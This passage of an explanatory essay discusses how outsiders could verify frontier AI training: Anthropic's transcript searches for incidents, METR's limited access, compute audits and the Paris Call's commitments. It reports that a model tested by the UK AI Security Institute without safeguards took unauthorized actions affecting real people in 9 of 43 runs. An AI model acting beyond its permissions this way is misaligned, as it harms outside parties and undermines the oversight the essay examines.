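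Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes in a company's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of model runs and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. Six people each reading one of the selected transcripts a minute would need about 13 working years to finish, so even evaluators with full access will depend heavily on the company's search tools.

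Government institutes also mainly test models. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and found that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

There appears to be no public account of an evaluator or government institute inspecting the chips or cluster logs behind a training run. Export inspectors check chips, but only to confirm that they are where the buyer said they would be, which is why the alleged Super Micro smugglers needed replica servers. METR's employee-like access might extend to job logs. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't publish but can show to evaluators, so a compute audit would fit the arrangement. METR's published work, however, has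 been about risk and the pace of research.

METR's access is also limited to what Anthropic can offer. METR may be able to use an Anthropic laptop to view the company's scheduling software, but not to enter Colossus or see SpaceX's billing system. To compare the two companies' records, METR would also need SpaceX's cooperation. A developer with its own site could give METR access to both the logs and the machines, but METR would have no second company's records to compare them with.

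Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Amazon and Google would both fail that test if it were applied to cloud companies as witnesses.

### What the Paris Call promises

In the Paris Call of November 2026, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The text calls for progress on verification but doesn't promise inspections of data centers or mention chips, training logs or access to sites.

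The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The list of signatories is as much of a problem for checking training runs as the wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the nine companies on the Dutch government's list, but Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX are not. Anthropic could invite an evaluator under the declaration even though most of the companies running its machines have made no such commitment. The nine governments on the list include France, Britain and Japan but not the United States, where those companies have many of their largest data centers.

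The declaration may help more with evidence from employees. The governments promise confidential channels through which staff and others can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels would be open to people who don't work for AI developers, so a technician employed by a landlord or a cloud company could use them too.
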